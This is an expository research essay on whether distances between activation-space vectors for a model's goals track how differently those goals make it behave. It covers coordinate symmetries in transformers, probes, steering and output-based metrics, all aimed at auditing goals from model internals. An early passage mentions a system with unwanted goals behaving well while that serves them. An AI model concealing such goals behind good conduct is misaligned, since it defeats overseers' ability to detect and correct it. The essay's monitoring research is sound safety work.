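# Whether distances in activation space measure differences between a model's goals

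## Activations, goals and the two distances being compared

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. The list at a given layer always has the same length, so one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. A network working toward one goal has different activations from the same network working toward another, and anyone with access to its internals can compute the distance or angle between the two vectors. That number does not necessarily measure how different the goals are.

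If distances in activation space measured differences between a model's goals, they would be very useful. Two goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time and lead to different behaviour only in rare circumstances, and a measurement inside the network could detect the difference before those circumstances arose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) name two further weaknesses of judging goals by behaviour alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with unwanted goals may still behave well for as long as good behaviour serves them.

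Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the residual stream after a given layer is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). The vectors in that paper's three models have several thousand entries, and two of the models have 32 layers. A 200-token reply from either of those two yields 6,400 vectors, so anyone who wants a single vector for a goal has to pick a layer and then pick some tokens or average over them.

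### Cosine and Euclidean distance

For two vectors u and v, the Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

‖u − v‖ = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = ( Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ ) / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Both depend only on the vectors' directions, because the formula divides by their lengths.

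The two measures can disagree about which vectors are close. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 and lie 9 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 and lie only 1.4 apart. An identity connects them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

Rescaling every vector to length 1 makes the squared Euclidean distance between u and v equal to 2(1 − cos(u, v)), so Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank any set of pairs in the same order. On raw activations, the two rankings can differ. Adding the same vector to both u and v does not change their Euclidean distance, but it usually changes their cosine.

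Euclidean distance also depends on the scale of a model's activations, which varies widely between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker examined, residual stream activations have a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A distance of 5 is therefore about half the length of an activation in Llama but about 1/8,000 of the length in Gemma.

### Five ways to give a goal a vector

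Researchers have to construct a vector to represent a goal, because no part of a network is labeled as one. They do this in at least five ways.

- The average activation under a stated goal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for roles, which are not quite goals. They listed 275 characters, instructed the model to play each in five different wordings, asked 240 questions per wording, discarded the replies in which a second model found too little of the role, and averaged the residual stream over the remaining text.
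- The difference of averages between two conditions: the mean activation over N examples that show a property, minus the mean over M examples that lack it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) contains a goal-like case, a vector that runs from non-altruistic to altruistic replies in Qwen 2.5-7B.
- The direction of a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property off activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and scores an activation h by the product w · h. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) the vector w takes the place of the difference of averages as the thing that experimenters add to a model's activations in order to change its output.
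- A learned goal embedding. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, designers often hand the agent a vector that tells it which goal to pursue. The method of *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) computes such a vector from the reward function itself.
- The activation shift from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data. One runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts, at the same layer and the same token. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this shift over 10,000 samples of text for the first five tokens.

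These five are different kinds of object, even when they have the same number of entries. An average activation is a location, determined mostly by factors that have little to do with the role or goal. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which the roles in their study differ account for 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations on ordinary chat, and they attributed the rest to the content and syntax of the replies. A difference of averages is a displacement. The subtraction has the advantage of removing whatever the two conditions share, but the result depends on the condition chosen for contrast.

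A probe's weight vector is a rule for turning activations into scores, not a location or a displacement. A good rule gives little weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the classical best linear rule, the Fisher discriminant, divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance. This gives (0.01, 1), which is at an angle of about 44 degrees to the original difference. Sadeghi and Becker found larger angles in real models. They built both kinds of direction for truthfulness and for sentiment from the same labelled texts, and the cosine similarity between the probe and the difference of averages was only 0.25 to 0.46. So two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 may represent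 the same concept and differ only in how they were computed.

Training may not force the geometry of goal embeddings to carry any information. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that random codes worked as well as learned ones in one set of agents. The fine-tuning shift compares two networks, and it reflects the subject of the training data as well as any change in what the model pursues. Minder and colleagues examined a model trained on false facts about baking and found traces of cooking in its activations on unrelated web text. They mostly removed such traces by mixing ordinary text into the training data, so the length of a shift partly reflects how uniform the data were.

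A distance between two goal vectors is therefore only worth interpreting if the same recipe, on comparable material, produced both.

### When two goals are the same goal

A goal here means whatever in a system ranks outcomes and so selects its actions. Reinforcement learning makes this exact with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1, and better policies have higher values. Language models seldom come with a known reward function for the goals they pursue in a conversation, so much of the research on them studies instructions, roles and traits as stand-ins for goals.

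In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to separate the form of a goal representation from its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. They argue that rewards are part of the form. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preference ordering over policies that the whole reward function induces. They base this on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a utility function representing a given set of preferences is unique only up to a positive affine change, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

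Suppose three outcomes have utilities (0, 1, 3). Doubling these and adding 5 gives (5, 7, 11), which represents the same preferences but is a Euclidean distance of 11.2 from the original list. The list (3, 1, 0) ranks the outcomes in the opposite order, yet it is only 4.2 from the original. Cosine similarity does better on these lists, giving 0.91 for the pair with the same preferences and 0.10 for the opposed pair. But adding 10 to every entry in both opposed lists, which also leaves the preferences unchanged, raises their cosine similarity to 0.98.

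In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of Euclidean distance between reward functions in general. Two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and order all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and order them in reverse. They also state that two reward functions order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can get from one to the other by some combination of multiplying by a positive constant, moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing its expected amount, and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Abel and Ho illustrate it with a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for each day's improvement. If she loses no reward for slipping back, her best plan is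 to slip back and improve again for ever. With a matching penalty for slipping back, the daily rewards don't change which behaviour is best. So a distance between rewards that is sound and complete, in the terms of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), must be zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way.

Not every goal fits this scheme. Abel and Ho report a theorem that for any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward depending only on the latest state can express. They also warn about combining goals. Suppose a rat can reach the big cheese by way of either the blue piece or the pink piece. If it followed the average of the two routes, it would not collect all three pieces. So the point halfway between two goal vectors may not represent a compromise between the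 goals.

An activation vector is a form in this sense. Mathematically, distances between forms need not match distances between meanings. Training may have produced such a match in a particular network, but only measurement can show whether it did.

### Behavioural divergence

The other side of the comparison needs a number for how differently two goals make a system act. In any one situation each goal yields a probability for every available action (for a language model, every possible next token), and statistics offers several ways to compare two such distributions P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is

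KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

It is zero only when the distributions agree, it has no upper limit, and it is not symmetric: from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it comes to 0.37, and in the other direction to 0.51. The Hellinger distance is symmetric and never exceeds 1:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))² )

The Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) chose it for this reason when they compared a model's outputs with its activations. Changes in the output can also be used to define a distance on activation space itself, called a pullback metric.

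Behavioural divergence is the average, over a stated set of situations, of a distance between the action probabilities that two goals produce. Suppose a system has two actions and can face two situations. In situation A, both goals give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). In situation B, the first goal still gives (0.9, 0.1), but the second gives (0.1, 0.9). The Hellinger distance is 0 in A and 0.63 in B. If B never occurs, the average is 0 and the goals are behaviourally identical. If B occurs a tenth of the time, the average is about 0.06, and if it occurs half the time, about 0.32. Changing how often B occurs changes neither the goals nor any vector computed for them from a fixed set of prompts.

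Real systems show the same dependence on which inputs are tested. Sadeghi and Becker pushed their models' activations along different directions and adjusted the strength until each push changed the predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same KL divergence. On questions that test truthfulness, the best probe direction then moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference-of-averages direction did. They caution that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues studied a case closer to goals, an agent in a grid world. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. Anything trying to reach the target would do the same, so these runs could not show whether the agent was also drawn to keys themselves. With the door removed and the key useless, it still picked up the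 key in 17 percent of runs.

An agent also helps to determine which situations it meets. Skalse and colleagues point out that checking a learned reward on test data validates it only for that data, and that optimising the reward takes the agent into situations outside it. They instead measure worst-case regret, which is roughly the most one could lose, as judged by one goal, by optimising the other. This avoids taking an average, but the result still depends on the environment, because the environment determines what the policies can bring about.

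The choice between KL and Hellinger can matter as much as the choice of situations. Suppose one pair of goals gives the same action probabilities in nine situations out of ten and nearly opposite ones in the tenth, (0.999, 0.001) against (0.001, 0.999). A second pair differs mildly in every situation, (0.7, 0.3) against (0.5, 0.5). The average Hellinger distance is larger for the second pair (0.15 against 0.10), but the average KL divergence is larger for the first (0.69 against 0.08). Someone who fears rare disasters has reason to prefer the KL ordering, but KL is harder to estimate. A model that reasons in text before it acts has usually settled on its action by the end of the reasoning, so the probability of that action is close to 1 and reveals little. Arghal and colleagues instead counted actions over repeated runs. An action that never appears in the sample for one goal then gets a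 probability of zero, which can make the KL divergence infinite. They used a bounded relative of KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

### The question as a test

With these definitions, an experiment can answer the question. The experimenter gives each goal in a set a vector, using the same method and layer for all of them, and computes the representational distance between every pair. The experimenter then measures the behavioural divergence of the same pairs over a stated set of situations, and checks whether pairs with larger distances also diverge more.

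Neuroscientists have long used this kind of test, which they call representational similarity analysis. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) lists the cosine distances for all pairs of items in each of two systems and computes the Spearman correlation between the lists, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Twenty goals give 190 pairs, but each goal appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Shuffling the goals' labels many times shows how high a correlation chance would produce. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) and *ReSi* (2024) use rank correlations similarly to test whether networks with dissimilar representations also function differently, but they measure distances between whole representations, while the test for goals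 needs distances between goals.

The choice of goals can decide the result, because if every pair differs in vocabulary as much as in substance, a high correlation may come from the words. Abel and Ho's pair "eat out less" and "cook at home more" is a useful kind of control because the two goals differ in form but mean nearly the same thing. A sound distance should put these close together and should also separate goals that have almost identical wording but different consequences.

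A positive result could support claims of very different strength. The strongest is that behavioural divergence is proportional to representational distance, so that doubling the distance between two goals doubles the difference in conduct. This cannot hold strictly between Euclidean distance, which has no upper limit, and Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. KL divergence does not fit either, because for small changes to an activation it grows with the square of the change, as Sadeghi and Becker note, and only its square root grows proportionally. A much weaker claim is that the two measures rank pairs of goals in the same order. Three separate pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3 with divergences 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60 agree perfectly in order but are far from proportional. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends rank correlation because a linear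 relation between two sets of distances is a questionable assumption unless there are grounds to trust it.

Either claim may hold only for goals whose vectors are already close. It may also hold at one layer but not the next, or in one model but not in another trained separately. If the two distances rank goals in the same order at one layer of one model, an auditor can use that layer to tell which of two goals differs more in behaviour from a third. To set a distance below which a change of goal is too small to worry about, the auditor would also need to know how much behaviour diverges at a given distance, and in which situations.

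## What a change of coordinates does to a distance

A test of this kind begins with the numbers in an activation vector, and those numbers are partly a matter of convention. Suppose one layer of a network produces an activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, replace h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

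exactly as before. Every later activation and every output stays the same, but the new vectors can have quite different lengths and angles.

Suppose two goals have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. If a change of coordinates stretches the first axis threefold, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The weight vector (2, 1) gives the original pair scores of 3 and 1, and (2/3, 1) gives the stretched pair the same scores. The Euclidean distance stays at 2 because the two vectors differ only along the second axis. Stretching the second axis threefold instead raises the distance to 6 and lowers the cosine similarity to −0.8.

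The order of the distances can change too. If a third goal has the vector (0, 1), then (1, 1) is at first closer to it than to (1, −1), with distances of 1 and 2 and cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 changes the distances to 3 and 2 and the cosine similarities to 0.32 and 0.8, so the order reverses on both measures. Even a claim about rank order can therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, although the system behaves identically in both.

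Several papers call this a gauge freedom, a term from physics. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured its effect by inserting an invertible matrix just before a trained network's final classifier and putting the inverse into the classifier's weights. In a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes, one such matrix stretched some directions up to 20 times as much as others. It changed the cosine similarity between images by 0.08 on average and gave about 37 percent of the images a new nearest neighbour, without changing any predictions. A matrix that only rotated the activations did not change the cosines, since rotations preserve lengths and angles. The argument therefore applies only where activations can be stretched without changing the network's function. Cain did not test transformers, whose normalisation layers might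 prevent this.

### Whether training fixes the angles

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that training can leave undetermined how much each coordinate is stretched. They studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. If training penalises only the size of the matrix product behind the predictions, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one solution gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly 0, while another gives the same pairs quite different similarities.

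Penalizing the user vectors and item vectors separately singles out one scaling, apart from rotations. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines measure similarity well. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training often combines several kinds of penalty and applies them differently in different layers. A learned goal embedding could be rescaled in the same way if an agent used it only through dot products with vectors for the available actions.

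Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the stretched version is not a permitted solution, because stretching changes the vectors' lengths. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the angles already reflect whatever stretch training produced.

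The proof requires the items to be more varied than Bouhsine assumes. If the only items are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both at length 1 but changes their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) rules this out because the same scaling would increase its length to 1.22, and a real catalogue has plenty of variety.

The remedy suits models whose training uses normalised vectors, such as the image-and-text model CLIP and many sentence encoders. Bouhsine concedes that it does not cover deep networks in which each layer's training settings implicitly determine a different stretch. Language model training scores only the probabilities of the next token, not the cosines between internal activations, so any constraint on the angles has to come from somewhere else, most likely the architecture.

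### What normalisation does to the residual stream

In a transformer, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream before it enters a block. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, among others, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Because of this division, no fixed change to the weights can undo a stretch along one axis for every input. Stretching the first axis threefold, for example, triples the length of (1, 0) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the layer would divide the two by different amounts. A rotation changes no lengths, so the layer divides each vector by the same amount as before, and a fixed change to the weights can undo the rotation.

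*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that when the gains are left in place and are sufficiently varied, the only rotations (including reflections) that leave the model's outputs unchanged are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Applying random changes of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B moved its output scores by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that once the gains are merged into the neighbouring weight matrices, any rotation leaves the outputs unchanged, and *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must use the same rotation. All of these changes preserve both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

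If everything that writes to the residual stream writes vectors ten times as long, the model's output also barely changes, because RMSNorm divides the factor out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Euclidean distances in the stream therefore have no fixed unit, and the large difference in activation length between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B need not affect what the models do.

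So Bouhsine's remedy carries over in part. The architecture of an RMSNorm model rules out coordinate changes that stretch the residual stream, so the cosine between two goal vectors there does not depend on how the weights are written down. But nothing in a language model's training rewards small angles between similar goals, as CLIP's training does for matching items, so the cosine is well defined but may not measure a difference in conduct. Sweeney also limits the theorem to coordinate changes that pass through the normalisation layers, so it does not exclude other ways for two transformers to compute the same function.

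The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. Adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream therefore has no effect on anything downstream. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 5 to every entry turns them into (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3) and raises their cosine similarity to 0.95, but the distance between them stays at 2.83. Anyone measuring cosines in such a model should first subtract each vector's own mean.

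### Other places to read a vector

The protection ends at the normalisation layer. A gain can take any nonzero value without changing the model's output, as long as the next weight matrix compensates, so cosines between vectors taken just after the gains are as arbitrary as those in the recommender systems.

Attention allows a similar change of coordinates. Each attention head computes a query vector q for one token and key vectors k for others, and only the products q · k determine how much information passes between them. Multiplying the head's queries by an invertible matrix Λ and its keys by the transposed inverse, Λ⁻ᵀ, leaves every product the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that no fixed inner product on queries or keys stays the same under all such changes.

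Many models use rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys. Yao and colleagues show that this limits the coordinate changes that preserve the model's function to a separate rotation and scaling of each pair. These changes can still alter cosine similarities, because they can scale different pairs by different amounts. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens.

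Attention also computes value vectors, which hold the information a head passes on. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom for value vectors. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a separate rescaling for each hidden unit in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models.

| Where the vector comes from | Changes that preserve the outputs | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
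|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations; one scale for the whole stream | Stays the same | Changes only by a common factor |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place; one scale; the same number added to every entry | Can change, unless one subtracts each vector's mean | Changes only by a common factor |
| Just after the normalisation gains | A separate scale for each coordinate | Can change | Can change |
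| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix, or a rotation and scale for each pair under rotary embedding | Can change | Can change |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | Can change | Can change |
| Feed-forward hidden units, Llama-style | A separate scale for each unit | Can change | Can change |

### Steering vectors and probe weights

Yao and colleagues also object to comparing different kinds of vector. A steering vector v built from a difference of averages is a displacement between activations, so a change of coordinates A turns it into Av. A probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw, which keeps the probe's score w · h the same for every activation h. If both vectors start as (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 1. Stretching the first axis threefold makes the steering vector (3, 1) and the probe's weights (1/3, 1). Their cosine similarity falls to 0.6, though w · v is still 2. Comparing the two requires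 adding an inner product that matches each displacement to a set of probe weights.

The angle between the Fisher discriminant and the difference between two groups depends on the units of the coordinates. In the earlier example, the difference was (1, 1), and the best linear rule was about 44 degrees away from it. If we measure the first coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, which is 10, the difference and the rule both become (0.1, 1), and the angle between them is zero.

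A rotation changes steering vectors and probe weights in the same way, because the transposed inverse of a rotation is the rotation itself. So the changes that RMSNorm allows don't affect the low cosines that Sadeghi and Becker found between the two in the residual stream. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector needs more justification, because their length doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. Doubling the scale of the stream doubles the displacement between two activations but halves the probe's weights.

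### What the optimiser selects

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, influences which of the available sets of coordinates a trained network ends up with. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features would be spread over many of them. They rotated a trained model of 200 million parameters at random and its loss barely changed, so the model does not need its particular axes to work. The outliers remained when they removed the preferred axes from the model's normalisation layers and retrained it. That left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the most likely cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately.

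Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested optimisers by training pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated. Under plain gradient descent, they stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights, which the initial rotation does not affect, differed by 56 percent. The models also stayed equivalent under Muon, a newer optimiser. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a variant of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, though practitioners usually still use Adam for the embeddings.

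Rotating the axes leaves cosines unchanged, so Adam's preference for certain axes does not by itself make cosines in a finished RMSNorm model arbitrary. The relative scale of different directions matters more, and inside attention it depends on details of training such as weight decay, which shrinks weights as training goes on. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so weight decay tends to balance queries against keys. This makes the scale less arbitrary, but for a reason unrelated to the model's goals.

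Training may give Euclidean geometry some meaning of its own. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which gradient descent puts independent concepts almost at right angles, even though the training objective does not single out an inner product. This offers some support for using cosines to detect unrelated concepts, but it doesn't establish how far apart two related goals should be.

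### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a principled way to choose the inner product. They work at the output of a language model, where each context has a vector λ, each word has a vector γ, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ does not change the probabilities. The last normalisation layer does not prevent a stretch here, because λ has already passed through it.

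Their principle is that two concepts should be at right angles if they can vary freely of each other. Language and gender can, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable, and arrive at the causal inner product

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally. A change of coordinates alters the covariance along with the vectors, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix in the first example. Stretching the first axis threefold gives that axis a variance of 9, and the inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) becomes 9/9 − 1 = 0, as it was before the stretch.

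The formula assumes that an inner product of this kind exists, that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, and that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. These assumptions still leave one number per dimension free. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

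They tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related ones, such as pairs of languages, were less so. Adding the formula's male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support. It reports that a method for extracting interpretable features from word vectors found no meaningful ones without the corresponding transformation, known as whitening.

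The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) applied whitening to words for joy and sadness, which would be expected to point in opposite directions, and found them nearly orthogonal too. It found the same for categories of randomly chosen words and for concepts in untrained word vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. Whitening also amplifies directions in which vectors hardly vary. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) examined a CLIP image encoder in which 95 of the 768 directions carry roughly two thirds of the average squared length before whitening and 12 percent after it. If the remaining directions are mostly noise, most of a whitened distance is noise too.

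A more basic problem with applying the repair to goals is that it defines a concept through pairs of single words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that it is unclear how to do this for sycophancy or truthfulness. Park and colleagues also do not address the intermediate layers, where most goal vectors come from. One could use the covariance of the activations there instead, but the argument about randomly drawn words would not justify it. Metrics based on a model's outputs do not require choosing a covariance matrix.

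### One model or several

Yao and colleagues agree that distances inside one fixed model are facts about that model, since its coordinates are fixed too. But they attribute those facts to the particular weights and the training that produced them, and they want to see the same geometry across repeated training runs before anyone generalises. Within one model, the choice of cosine or Euclidean distance still lacks a justification, which an experiment could supply. If distances in the model's residual stream predicted behavioural divergence over a varied set of goals, an auditor could use them for similar goals in that model, regardless of why they worked. If distances between keys did not predict it, a rescaling that leaves behaviour unchanged might still make them predictive.

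The cosine of two goal vectors from separately trained models is undefined until someone specifies how the models' coordinates correspond. Randomly rotating the residual stream of a 4,096-dimensional model and adjusting the weights to compensate produces a second model with the same behaviour, but the vectors for the same goal in the two models will typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Sweeney demonstrated the practical effect with two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that differed by a known reordering and sign flip of their coordinates. With an adapter, a small set of extra weights, the first version classified the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945. Applying both the reordering and the sign flips to the adapter gave an accuracy of 0.944 in the second version, while applying only the reordering gave 0.523, no better than the model without the adapter.

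Activations are much easier to compare between a model and its fine-tuned descendant. Sweeney found that 96 to 100 percent of coordinates kept their places within the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, which makes it reasonable to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, no reordering with sign flips gave a match across the full set of coordinates that held up on new data. Computing distances within each model and comparing the two lists avoids matching coordinates, but each list still depends on its own model's metric.

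## Distances built from the model's outputs

A change of coordinates that leaves every output the same cannot affect a distance that depends only on outputs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) defines such a distance for the vectors that a model converts directly into probabilities, which in a language model are the vectors in the last layer. Two vectors are close if they produce similar outputs. Other papers extend the same distance to the inner layers, where most goal vectors come from.

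### From vectors to probabilities

As with the causal inner product, λ is the model's vector for the context and γ_y its vector for the token y. The softmax formula turns their products, the logits, into probabilities:

P(y | λ) = exp( λ · γ_y − A(λ) ), where A(λ) = ln Σ_y exp( λ · γ_y )

The term A(λ) is the log-normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its gradient ∇A(λ) is the average token vector, with each token weighted by its probability. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives

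KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ) · (λ′ − λ)

This quantity, called a Bregman divergence, is the height of the curve A at λ′ above its tangent at λ. For a step of a given size, the divergence is larger where A bends sharply than where it is almost straight.

With only two tokens, the probabilities depend on the gap z between the two logits, and A becomes ln(1 + eᶻ). Moving the gap from 0 to 2 raises the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a KL divergence of about 0.43. Moving it from 6 to 8 raises the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9997, a divergence of about 0.003. Both steps have a Euclidean length of 2, but the first changes the output about 150 times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

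No fixed inner product can reproduce this difference, because the two steps have the same length and direction. That includes the causal inner product, which three of the same researchers proposed earlier. Park and colleagues point out that its guarantees concern differences between logits, and that the same change in a logit difference can change probabilities by very different amounts.

### Two sets of coordinates

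The gradient φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) also labels each output distribution. If A curves in every direction, each λ corresponds to exactly one φ and vice versa, so both are coordinates for the same distributions. Park and colleagues call λ the primal coordinate and φ the dual one. In the two-token example, φ is the probability of the first token. Moving λ from 0 to 2 raises φ by 0.38, while moving λ from 6 to 8 raises φ by only 0.002.

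A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so two vectors have a different midpoint in each. Suppose an image model assigns probabilities (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) to a black dog, a black-and-white dog and a white dog for one caption, and (0.01, 0.19, 0.80) for another. Averaging the λ vectors multiplies the probabilities together, takes square roots and rescales, giving about (0.24, 0.52, 0.24). Averaging the φ vectors gives the plain mixture, (0.405, 0.19, 0.405). Park and colleagues observed the first effect in a real model, where the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. Depending on the coordinates, the midpoint of two goal vectors could therefore favour whatever both goals allow or mix the two behaviours.

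### Adding a probe to an activation

A probe with weights β scores a vector by the product β · λ. The common way to steer with it is to add it to the vector, giving λ + tβ for some strength t. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. Probe weights and activations respond to a change of coordinates in opposite ways, as Yao and colleagues pointed out, and token vectors respond like the weights. Since φ is an average of token vectors, β can be added to φ consistently in any coordinates, but not to λ. Their alternative, dual steering, looks for the vector λ′ that satisfies

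φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ

They prove that this is the least disruptive way to reach a given probe score. Suppose KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) has a minimum among the vectors λ′ with β · λ′ = c. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ′ is φ(λ′) − φ(λ). At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the score at c, so it must be a multiple of β.

A second part of the theorem shows that, among vectors with probe score c, minimising the total divergence also minimises side effects. It assumes that the probe score alone fixes the probability of the concept, and that the output distribution splits into a concept part and a part for everything else. The total divergence is then the sum of a concept term, which is the same for every vector with score c, and a term for everything else, which measures the side effects.

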